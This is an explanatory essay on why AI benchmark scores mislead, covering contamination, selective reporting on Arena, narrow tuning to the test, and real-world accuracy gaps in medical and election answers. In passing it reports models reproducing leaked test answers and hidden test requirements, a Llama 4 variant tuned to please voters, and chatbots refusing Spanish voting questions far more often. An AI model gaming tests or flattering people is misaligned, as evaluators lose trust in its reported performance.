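Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) describes how news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a huge improvement. The same caution applies to factual questions. AA-Omniscience tests models without tools, so its scores don't show how accurate a chatbot would be with web search.

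### What rankings can show when scores cannot

Benchmarks have been useful despite these problems. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist interviewed about his book on benchmarks in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), calls them "the mistake that made machine learning." In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts the usual criticisms that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do. According to statistical theory, researchers should keep test questions locked away, but they put them online and competed on the same ones for years.

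Yet the field made enormous progress this way. Hardt's main example is ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs that was central to the advances in image recognition in the 2010s. Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other sets of images too. When researchers built a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, and trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

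Hardt concludes that rankings carry over from one test to another much better than scores do. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo cites a study by Recht and colleagues, who made a new set of test images for ImageNet. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking barely changed. Someone who relied on the original scores would have expected far too few errors but still picked the best model.

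A ranking may be enough for competition to work. If one developer lets accuracy slip and its rivals don't, it will drop down the list even if the scores are too high. But users can't tell from a ranking whether they can safely stop checking. With the payoffs in the inspection game, a check is worthwhile once more than 5% of answers are wrong, and the top-ranked chatbot's error rate could be above or below that. The ranking also wouldn't change if every developer skimped on accuracy to the same degree.

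Koyejo compares these two uses of a benchmark to a compass, which shows the direction of improvement, and a certificate, which shows that a system is good enough to use. A developer that misreads the compass wastes some of its own time and money, while a wrong certificate harms users. Koyejo cites interviews in which people who had used benchmarks, or decided against them, made a similar distinction. They all used benchmarks to compare models, but those who worked on products or policy often found them inadequate for important decisions.

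Hardt doubts that rankings of language models are as dependable as those of the ImageNet period. Language models train on vast amounts of internet text, so a worse model may rank higher because its training data included more material like the test. He suggests giving every model the same practice material before testing it.

A ranking that combines many tests can also reverse the order of two models when other models join. Suppose a leaderboard averages models' places on three tests, and model A beats model B on two of them. A leads with an average place of 1.33, against 1.67 for B. Two weaker models then join, and both finish behind A and B on those two tests but beat A, though not B, on the third. A's average place falls to 2 and B takes the lead, although neither model has changed. An index that averages scores avoids this problem, but its order still depends on how much weight each test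 gets.

Even the model that deserves first place on a benchmark may not be good enough for the job. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

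## How benchmark scores rise without matching gains in accuracy

A developer can raise a benchmark score by making its model more accurate, but other methods often take far fewer resources. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a small model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples averaged 42.5% across six benchmarks. Another copy trained on about 13,700 examples, including the benchmarks' questions three times each, and averaged 53.3%. A third copy trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples and averaged 61.2%. Training on the benchmark questions therefore produced more than half the improvement that 1.2 million ordinary examples did, with about 1% as much data.

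Benchmark scores can rise more than accuracy does in four ways. Accidental contamination occurs when test questions or answers unintentionally reach a model through its training data or a web search. Deliberate training on the test, which is close to fraud, occurs when the developer adds them to the training data on purpose. Selective reporting means measuring many times and publishing the best result. Narrow improvement means the model does get better, but mainly at what the test rewards. This can be honest, yet outsiders may see the same high score as from deliberate training on the test.

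### How test questions reach a model

Language models train on text from the web, where people post benchmarks, discuss them and publish solutions. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was especially exposed because its problems came from public software projects whose records also contain the fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter that the problem never mentioned, but the model's written reasoning included the parameter and a guess at which version of the software had introduced it. This can happen without cheating, because a developer that wants its model to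 write good code will naturally train it on public code.

A model that can search the web may find a benchmark's answers during the test. This is a problem for BrowseComp, which tests whether models can track down obscure facts online. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* lowers the model's score from 83.97% to 83.73% because an improved check flagged three more "unintended solutions". The check flagged 11 in a set-up where several AI agents worked together. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 problems, and the agents still got eight right. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card* reports that a smaller model still got five of 11 right in the same exercise, so the leak wasn't needed in 13 of the 22 cases. The corrections are all below one percentage point, but they cover only what Anthropic's first check missed.

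### Fresh questions that resemble the old ones

One way to detect contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular public set of school maths problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their employer, Scale AI, paid people to write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, without AI help. For the comparison to work, the two sets had to be equally hard. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Two models older than GSM8k, which therefore could not have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets.

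Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did somewhat worse. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, possibly because their training data was cleaner. Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that these models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Mistral Large, the strongest Mistral model, was the only one in its family without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for only one model.

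Contamination did not explain all of the drops. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's text word for word tended to drop further, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the worst drops came from Math-Shepherd, a model that showed little sign of having memorised the problems. Its developers trained it using a second model that scored each step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this second model passed on information about how to solve GSM8k's problems, even if the problems never appeared in the training data. It is hard to say whether that counts as training on the test or as narrow improvement, because the developers were trying to teach the model to reason about school maths and may have taught it to reason about one set of problems instead.

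### Contamination in current models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) finds much stronger evidence of memorisation. It tested four public base models, which can continue a text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers. It also reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble", from HumanEval, a set of coding problems.

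The researchers counted a question as leaked only if a model reproduced it completely, along with the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
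| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE's fall from first place to last doesn't prove that it is the weakest of the four, because the adjustment also takes away credit for leaked questions that a model could have answered anyway. On GSM8k, ERNIE's score drops from 91% to 17% because 80% of the problems leaked. Going by the published figures, it got about 86% of the remaining problems right, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. Either the model is good at school maths or the remaining problems had also leaked and the strict matching rule missed them. Its true average is probably between 68.6 and 85.2, a range that includes the averages of all the other models.

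Baidu may have added the tests to ERNIE's training data on purpose, or it may only have done less to filter them out. Copies of these benchmarks have been on the web for years, and a developer that collects enough text will pick them up. But DeepSeek and Tencent, which makes Hy3, train on much of the same web, and their models leaked few problems. Whether Baidu acted on purpose hardly matters for the deterrence condition, because a developer that saves money on filtering gets the same higher score as one that cheats.

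The study also tested finished models as coding agents. On 89 familiar programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded 83.8% of the time, but its success rate fell to 68.0% when the tasks were slightly altered and the tests changed to match. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the altered tasks may have been harder. Kimi's output also sometimes included requirements that appeared only in a benchmark's hidden tests. When the researchers asked it to list its instructions for a task about harmonising a melody, its answer included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test would check, although the task mentioned none. A harmony textbook gives similar ranges, so this case isn't conclusive. But hidden requirements also appeared in Kimi's output while it was solving nine of 63 tasks, compared with only one for its predecessor.

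For closed models, outsiders must rely on less direct signs. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could supply a missing answer option from a multiple-choice question. A model that has memorised the question can do this even when nothing in the rest of the question reveals the option. All three succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on questions from established benchmarks, which suggests that they had seen some of the benchmark questions before.

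### Private questions and later questions

Evaluators can also try to prevent contamination by keeping the questions private. Scale AI held back GSM1k for this reason, and promised to publish it by June 2025 or once several public models had scored 95%. However, to test a closed model, an evaluator must send the questions to the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues believed that developers don't normally train on such data, but kept extra problems in reserve in case one did. Outsiders also can't check private questions for the evaluator's mistakes.

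Evaluators can also use questions that are newer than the model's training data. They can then compare models whose training data ends before the questions appeared with models whose data ends later. If only the later models do unusually well, the questions have probably leaked. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) combines the two methods. It kept its questions about companies' annual reports off the public web until the benchmark's release and compared models with different cut-off dates. It warns that a benchmark no model has seen may be partly contaminated a few months after publication.

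### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Selective reporting doesn't require any knowledge of the questions. The best-known dispute over it concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and chooses the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor *i* a strength π*ᵢ* and assumes that *i* beats *j* with probability π*ᵢ*/(π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). On the site's scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the time.

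In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some developers could enter several unreleased variants of a model under false names, see how each one did and publish only the best. In the three months before Meta released its Llama 4 models in spring 2025, Meta tested 27 variants and Google tested 10. They found no such tests by academic labs. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

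Testing many variants and publishing only the best score raises that score even if the variants are all equally good. Each measured score includes a random error because the number of voters is limited. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that one variant's error is less than *z* standard deviations above zero is Φ(*z*), and the chance that all *n* variants' errors are is Φ(*z*)*ⁿ*. For 27 variants, this chance reaches one half at *z* = 1.95, and the largest positive error averages 2.0 standard deviations. New models' scores in the study had margins of error of about ±20 points, or a standard deviation of about 10.

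| Equally good variants tested | Average luck of the best one | In points, if the standard deviation is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

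The site's operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the gap between the identical copies is within the margin of error, and that the paper's simulated gain of 100 points depends on an arbitrarily chosen spread. (The paper puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.) LMArena calculates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. This agrees with the table if the standard deviation is about 5 instead of 10, and quadrupling the number of votes would halve the standard deviation. The two sides therefore disagree more about the size of the error than about how selection works. An 11-point lead adds less than two percentage points to a model's win rate, but it can still decide which model ranks first when the top models are close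 together.

LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that variants usually differ in quality, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find the best one. If the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10, the measured scores will have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22. The top-scoring variant will seem about 45 points better than average. On average, about 36 of those points will be real, and the other 9 will disappear as new visitors vote.

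But the 36 real points measure what visitors like, so selective reporting overlaps here with narrow improvement. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* recounts that one version of Meta's Llama 4 reached second place with long, lively answers full of emojis, while the version Meta released to the public was much terser. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. The votes were genuine, and Meta had labelled the ranked version "experimental", but anyone who chose Llama 4 because of its rank got a different model.

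### Learning from the test's own users

Large developers also received more of the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 models with public weights shared about 30%. To measure the effect of such data, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested the copies against a Llama model of similar size on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site. The win rate rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve; they were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

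LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result is not evidence about scores on the live site. That is a fair objection to the 112% figure. However, the paper also found that ArenaHard's rankings closely match those from human votes, and that 7.3% of the questions visitors asked in December 2024 came up again word for word in January. A developer that trains on last month's questions is learning from what real people ask, but it is also training on part of next month's test.

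Arena's rules have changed since then, though less than Singh and colleagues wanted. They asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a developer may test at once. Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, still lets developers test several variants privately and withdraw them. Arena now treats a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. A developer that wants a score at launch, before the model is generally available, must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model if the released one differs. These rules address lucky scores and cases like Llama 4, but they don't stop a developer from choosing the variant that visitors find most charming. Arena also still shares conversations with developers that test unreleased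 models.

### Effort on the measured part of a job

Narrow improvement needs no bad intentions, only a reward for part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test results. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Critics expect them to drop whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity and clear speech. (Some teachers go further. In 1989 one in South Carolina gave her pupils the answers.)

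In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total. More time on one task therefore means less for another, and the worker favors the tasks that pay best. If the employer can measure only one task and rewards it, the worker puts less effort into the others. In this model, the employer may do better paying a fixed wage, even when a good measure of one task exists. More generally, the harder it is to measure the rest of a job, the weaker the reward for the measurable part should be.

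Suppose a developer has eight engineers working on accuracy, and users ask equally often about medicine and welfare benefits. With no engineers, 10% of the answers in each subject are wrong. The first engineer on a subject removes 16 errors per thousand answers, the second removes 14, and so on down to 2 for the eighth. With four engineers on each subject, both error rates are 4.8%. Then a benchmark on medicine becomes popular, and the developer moves all eight engineers to medicine. The error rate there falls to 2.8% and the benchmark score rises, but the error rate for welfare benefits goes back up to 10%. The error rate across all questions rises from 4.8% to 6.4%.

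The theory doesn't imply that chatbots would be more accurate without benchmarks. A fixed wage works in the model because people do a fair amount of work without a bonus. If users rarely check answers, a developer's only reason to work on welfare questions may be its engineers' pride, so a medical benchmark can at most take away the effort they made out of pride. Moving the engineers in the example from welfare to medical questions would also do less harm if much of their work helped with both subjects.

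Coding is a milder example. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to decide whether a model has fixed a program, while in real projects the people who maintain the software decide whether to accept the change. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject many of the fixes that pass the tests. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, doesn't regard this as a basic limit on what models can do, since more human feedback might help. But a developer that watches only the score has little reason to improve the qualities that maintainers care about.

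### Whether gaming makes benchmarks useless

Benchmark scores still carry some information despite these problems. Even the models with the largest drops on GSM1k could solve many new problems. Phi-2 did 6% worse than on the old set but still solved more than half, about as many as a model over 25 times its size. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a contaminated benchmark keeps some value, mostly in the hard questions that haven't leaked.

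A gamed test can also rank models correctly. If every developer's score is five points too high, the order doesn't change. Two models switch places only if the weaker one's score is inflated more than the stronger one's, and the difference exceeds the true gap between them. In the table of base models above, MiMo, Hy3 and DeepSeek are about two points apart, so a few points of leakage are enough to reorder them. A model that led by 15 points would probably keep its place. This fits Hardt's finding that rankings hold up better than scores in image recognition.

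Small differences in score between leading models are much less dependable. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified to catch wrong fixes that had passed the original tests. The success rates of the top five agents fell by about 15 percentage points on average, and all of the top 30 changed rank. The former top five moved to fifth, first, eighth, third and sixth place, so a buyer who had picked any of them would still have had one of the best agents, even though a developer's claim to first place would have been wrong.

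Gaming a test also becomes less attractive if the questions are hidden and change often. Suppose an evaluator has 50,000 private questions about welfare benefits and uses 500 of them each time. A developer has a model that gets 80% right, obtains one set of 500, and trains the model on the answers. The next set will contain about five of those questions, and the model could already answer four of them, so its score rises by only 0.2 percentage points. To gain two points, the developer would have to train it on the answers to 5,000 questions. That takes a lot of work, and it would also help real users who ask those questions. The easiest way to raise the score may then be to make the model more accurate on welfare benefits, although the developer still has no reason to work on subjects outside the pool.

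### What the remedies cost

Good benchmark questions are expensive to produce. Scale AI's writers produced 2,108 problems to get the 1,205 in GSM1k, because reviewers rejected many and the team discarded others to match the older GSM8k set. If writing and checking a problem costs $40, each usable one costs about $70. If a medical question takes $400 of a specialist's time, each usable one would cost about $700 at the same rejection rate, and a 3,000-question test would cost about $2.1 million. Replacing questions after each leak would add to that cost.

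The benchmark that replaces an outdated one can also be flawed. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, because an audit had found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, and others had tests that let incomplete ones pass. By the time of the audit, the best models' success rate on the benchmark had risen from 23% to 80% in eight months. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks flagged by an automatic filter, so checking this one benchmark took at least 1,430 expert reviews.

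| Remedy | Main cost | Who might pay |
|---|---|---|
| New questions that resemble the old ones | Writers and reviewers | Data companies, research funders |
| Private questions | Secure storage, and fewer outsiders to spot mistakes | Evaluators, or buyers through subscriptions |
| Questions newer than the training data | Rewriting with every generation of models, and scores that are hard to compare over time | Evaluators and their funders |
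| Searching training data for test questions | Engineers' time, and perhaps a lower score | Developers, since only they have the data |
| Publishing every variant's score | Little money, but embarrassment for developers | Developers |
| Fresh votes after release | A delay before the score is final | Visitors, who vote for free |

Developers have the money to fund stricter tests, and those whose models weren't trained on leaked questions have a reason to do so, because a stricter test would raise their ranking. A developer whose score depends on leaked questions benefits from keeping the existing test. Data companies such as Scale AI gain publicity from a respected benchmark, but they also sell to AI developers.

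Welfare questions may be among the cheaper ones to renew. An evaluator can generate them synthetically, as the Open Data Institute did. Many British benefit rates change every April, and each change allows new questions that cannot be in any existing model's training data. The government already publishes the correct answers, so the evaluator only has to pay for running the test and checking that the generated questions make sense.

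## Why accuracy in use differs from accuracy in tests

Even a fresh, private test with perfect marking can be a poor guide to how often people get wrong answers. A test question about Guardian's Allowance can state every relevant fact, but a carer may not think to mention that one of the child's parents is still alive. The evaluator may have tested the developer's best model while the carer uses the free one, and the developer may have changed the product since the test.

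Accuracy in use therefore differs from accuracy in tests for four reasons. People ask different questions, they ask them in a different way, they use a different system from the one tested, and that system changes over time. None of this requires cheating, and it doesn't always lower accuracy. A chatbot that can search the web may do better in use than in a test that makes it answer from memory.

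### Different questions

A model's overall accuracy depends on how often each kind of question comes up. If a share *w*ₖ of the questions are of kind *k*, and the model gets a share *a*ₖ of those right, then

accuracy = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …

The table applies this to two models. Nine in ten of the test's questions are easy, but only six in ten of the questions people ask are easy.

| | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Accuracy in the test | Accuracy in use |
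|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 45% | 90% | 75% |
| Model B | 91% | 71% | 89% | 83% |

Model A scores 90% in the test and 75% in use, although every test question was fair. The share of easy questions is 30 percentage points higher in the test than in use, and Model A is 50 points more accurate on easy questions than on hard ones, which produces the 15-point gap (0.30 × 50). The mix of easy and hard questions also changes which model is better. Model A scores one point higher than the other model in the test but eight points lower in use, so even a buyer who ignored the scores and relied only on the test ranking would pick the wrong model.

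An evaluator can publish accuracy for each kind of question, so that a hospital or a charity can weight the results by the mix of questions it asks. The public's mix is harder to learn, because developers hold the conversations. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes a story by the American broadcaster NPR, Anthropic sampled conversations from one week in September 2026. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in the United States. Outsiders could not have produced that figure and cannot easily check it.

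If a test of 3,000 questions copied the real mix exactly, it would probably contain no requests for voting advice, which make up only 0.01% of that mix. Evaluators who care about rare but serious questions therefore have to overrepresent them, and the overall score then no longer estimates accuracy in use.

### Different users

Most benchmarks give a model a complete, well-formed question. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) examined what happens when ordinary people ask the questions. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache on a night out. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

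The researchers gave these scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK. Some consulted one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
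| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a model were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, so accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points because the model received less information or misunderstood it. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out some necessary details, and only seven of those people mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care, while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

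At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the person's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and people were not very good at picking the right one. Strictly, this loss lies outside deployed accuracy because a correct suggestion was on the screen, but that distinction makes little difference to a patient who follows the wrong one.

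Tests without real users did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues collected 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it for the matching scenario scored below 20%. The researchers also had an AI model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they struggled with different scenarios than people did.

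The experiment ran between August and October 2024, so its models are more than two years old. Current models know more medicine and may be better at asking for missing details, although Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether such gains would reach users. The participants were also acting out a written scenario for £2.25. Someone with a real headache has more reason to describe it fully, but may be too frightened or ill to do it well. The study is therefore a poor guide to the size of the gap today, but much better evidence that evaluators can't work out the gap from a benchmark and have to test people. That need not be very expensive, since the participants' fees came to about £3,000, not counting the doctors' and researchers' time.

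### A different system

The product people use may put a different harness around the model than a test does. Outsiders often test through the API, which lets software send requests to a model without the consumer app, because this is easy to automate. As with GPT-6 Astra on puzzle games, a result from one set-up may not apply to the other.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company made its coding agent, Claude Code, worse three times in spring 2026 without changing the underlying model.

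| What changed | Purpose | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | Shorter waits | 4 March to 7 April |
| The software deleted old reasoning after an hour's pause, and a bug then made it do so at every later turn | Faster, cheaper restarts | 26 March to 10 April |
| A new instruction limited most final answers to 100 words | Less wordy output | 16 to 20 April |

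These changes did not affect the API, so a benchmark that used it would not have detected any problem. Anthropic's own tests also missed much of the damage. Medium effort had scored only slightly worse, and several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the word limit. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop, which is consistent with the Open Data Institute's finding that models become less accurate when they have to be concise. Anthropic says users' reports led it to the causes.

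Anthropic deliberately traded quality for speed when it cut reasoning effort, and it now calls that the wrong choice. It had announced the change inside the product and later made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the high setting after customers complained. Carers who ask a chatbot about benefits would be less likely than those customers to notice such a cut.

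The same model can also perform differently depending on which company runs it. Anyone with enough computing power can host a model whose weights are public, and each host chooses its own software and settings. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at several hosts with questions from AIME, an American maths competition. The typical score was 93% at many of them but 80% on Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft said an older version of the software had not applied the high reasoning effort requested. Maths scores are a poor measure of factual accuracy, but the same setting can affect both. A customer who chooses a model by its benchmark score therefore also needs to know which host's version was tested.

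### Changes after the test

Accuracy in use can also fall by accident. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure intermittently made Claude's answers worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that users complained of poor or inconsistent responses, but the problems at first looked like normal variation. Some users suspected Anthropic of lowering quality to save money. Willison (2025) quotes the company's denial that it ever reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load."

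Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the problems users reported with Claude to three separate faults. One sent some requests to servers meant for much longer conversations. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a third sometimes made the model overlook the most likely next word. The company's tests did not detect the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

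A test could easily miss a fault of this kind. The misdirected requests made up less than 1% of requests to one model at first, and 16% in the worst hour. Suppose the model's error rate was normally 10% but rose to 30% on those requests. Its overall error rate in the worst hour would then be 13.2%. On a test of 200 questions, that means about 26 errors instead of 20, a difference that could well be due to chance. Some users would have fared much worse than average, because their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

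The first fault began on 5 August. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, reported on 12 September that the company had found the causes and put fixes in place. So for about five weeks, a July benchmark score would have overstated the accuracy some customers were getting.

A chatbot that searches the web can become less accurate even if its developer's software works perfectly. The Washington Post asked six popular chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports frequent errors in more than 3,000 guides. Many of the errors came from websites that had incorrect information and seemed to be partly AI-written. A developer can't control what appears on such sites between tests, although it can try to choose better sources.

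### Tests of the products people use

Some organisations now test chatbots on the kinds of questions the public asks, and several run these tests on the consumer products themselves. Their results are closer to accuracy in use than most benchmark scores are, but they still need careful interpretation.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, covers about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists at 22 broadcasters found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was poor sourcing, and only 20% of the answers had major problems with accuracy. The answers date from mid-2025, but The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites a May 2026 study summary according to which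 the four chatbots in its title remained unreliable on news.

The largest recent test concerned the American midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned it from Dewey Digital, part of the consultancy Dewey Square Group. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that the researchers put questions to seven AI products from five companies, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search. They took the wording from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people search for. This is a sensible method without access to real conversations, although people probably write more to a chatbot than they type into a search box.

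In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or got a stated fact wrong. These included the 5.9% of all answers that could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated in one in three answers, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. In one example from Bot Mutiny, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Someone who relied on them might discover the error only after losing the chance to register.

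The language of the question also mattered. According to Gardner, 32% of questions about voting in Spanish produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A test only in English would have missed this difference. Whether the difference counts as lower accuracy depends on the scoring rule, since a refusal doesn't give voters false information, such as the wrong election day.

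NPR covered the findings in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) and asked the companies to respond. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of their work through the API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website and found them similar.

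Anthropic's objection is plausible in principle. The consumer app has its own instructions, and Anthropic said it had recently updated them to improve how Claude handles requests for voting advice, which a test through the API could miss. Results through the API and in an Anthropic product can differ, as they did in the Claude Code episode, although there the API gave the better results. The nonprofit's comparison answers the objection directly, but it was internal, so readers can't tell how many questions it covered or how close the answers were. A small published comparison would settle the matter. If the researchers put 300 of the questions to both versions, and Claude got about 100 wrong through the API but only 30 wrong on the website, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance.

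Other tests of election answers that autumn produced quite different figures. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. In the Washington Post's test, chatbots failed 48% of the time to say which congressional district an address was in. These figures don't contradict the 13.9%, because an evaluator who counts incomplete answers will find more faults than one who counts only false statements, and a guide to every race at an address is harder to produce than an answer to a single question about a deadline. A developer or a critic could therefore truthfully quote whichever figure best supported their case.

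None of these results shows how answers vary from day to day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, designed its benchmark for this purpose. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff asked leading AI models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact checkers marked the answers on five criteria:

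- factuality, which covers accurate claims and a fair account of the evidence
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness, meaning current information and some recognition of when it may be stale
- consistency over time and between different wordings
- civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy

Many answers were reliable, and no answer contained the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated policies or figures as current. Several also gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. That would be a serious error for someone who lives where the answer doesn't apply.

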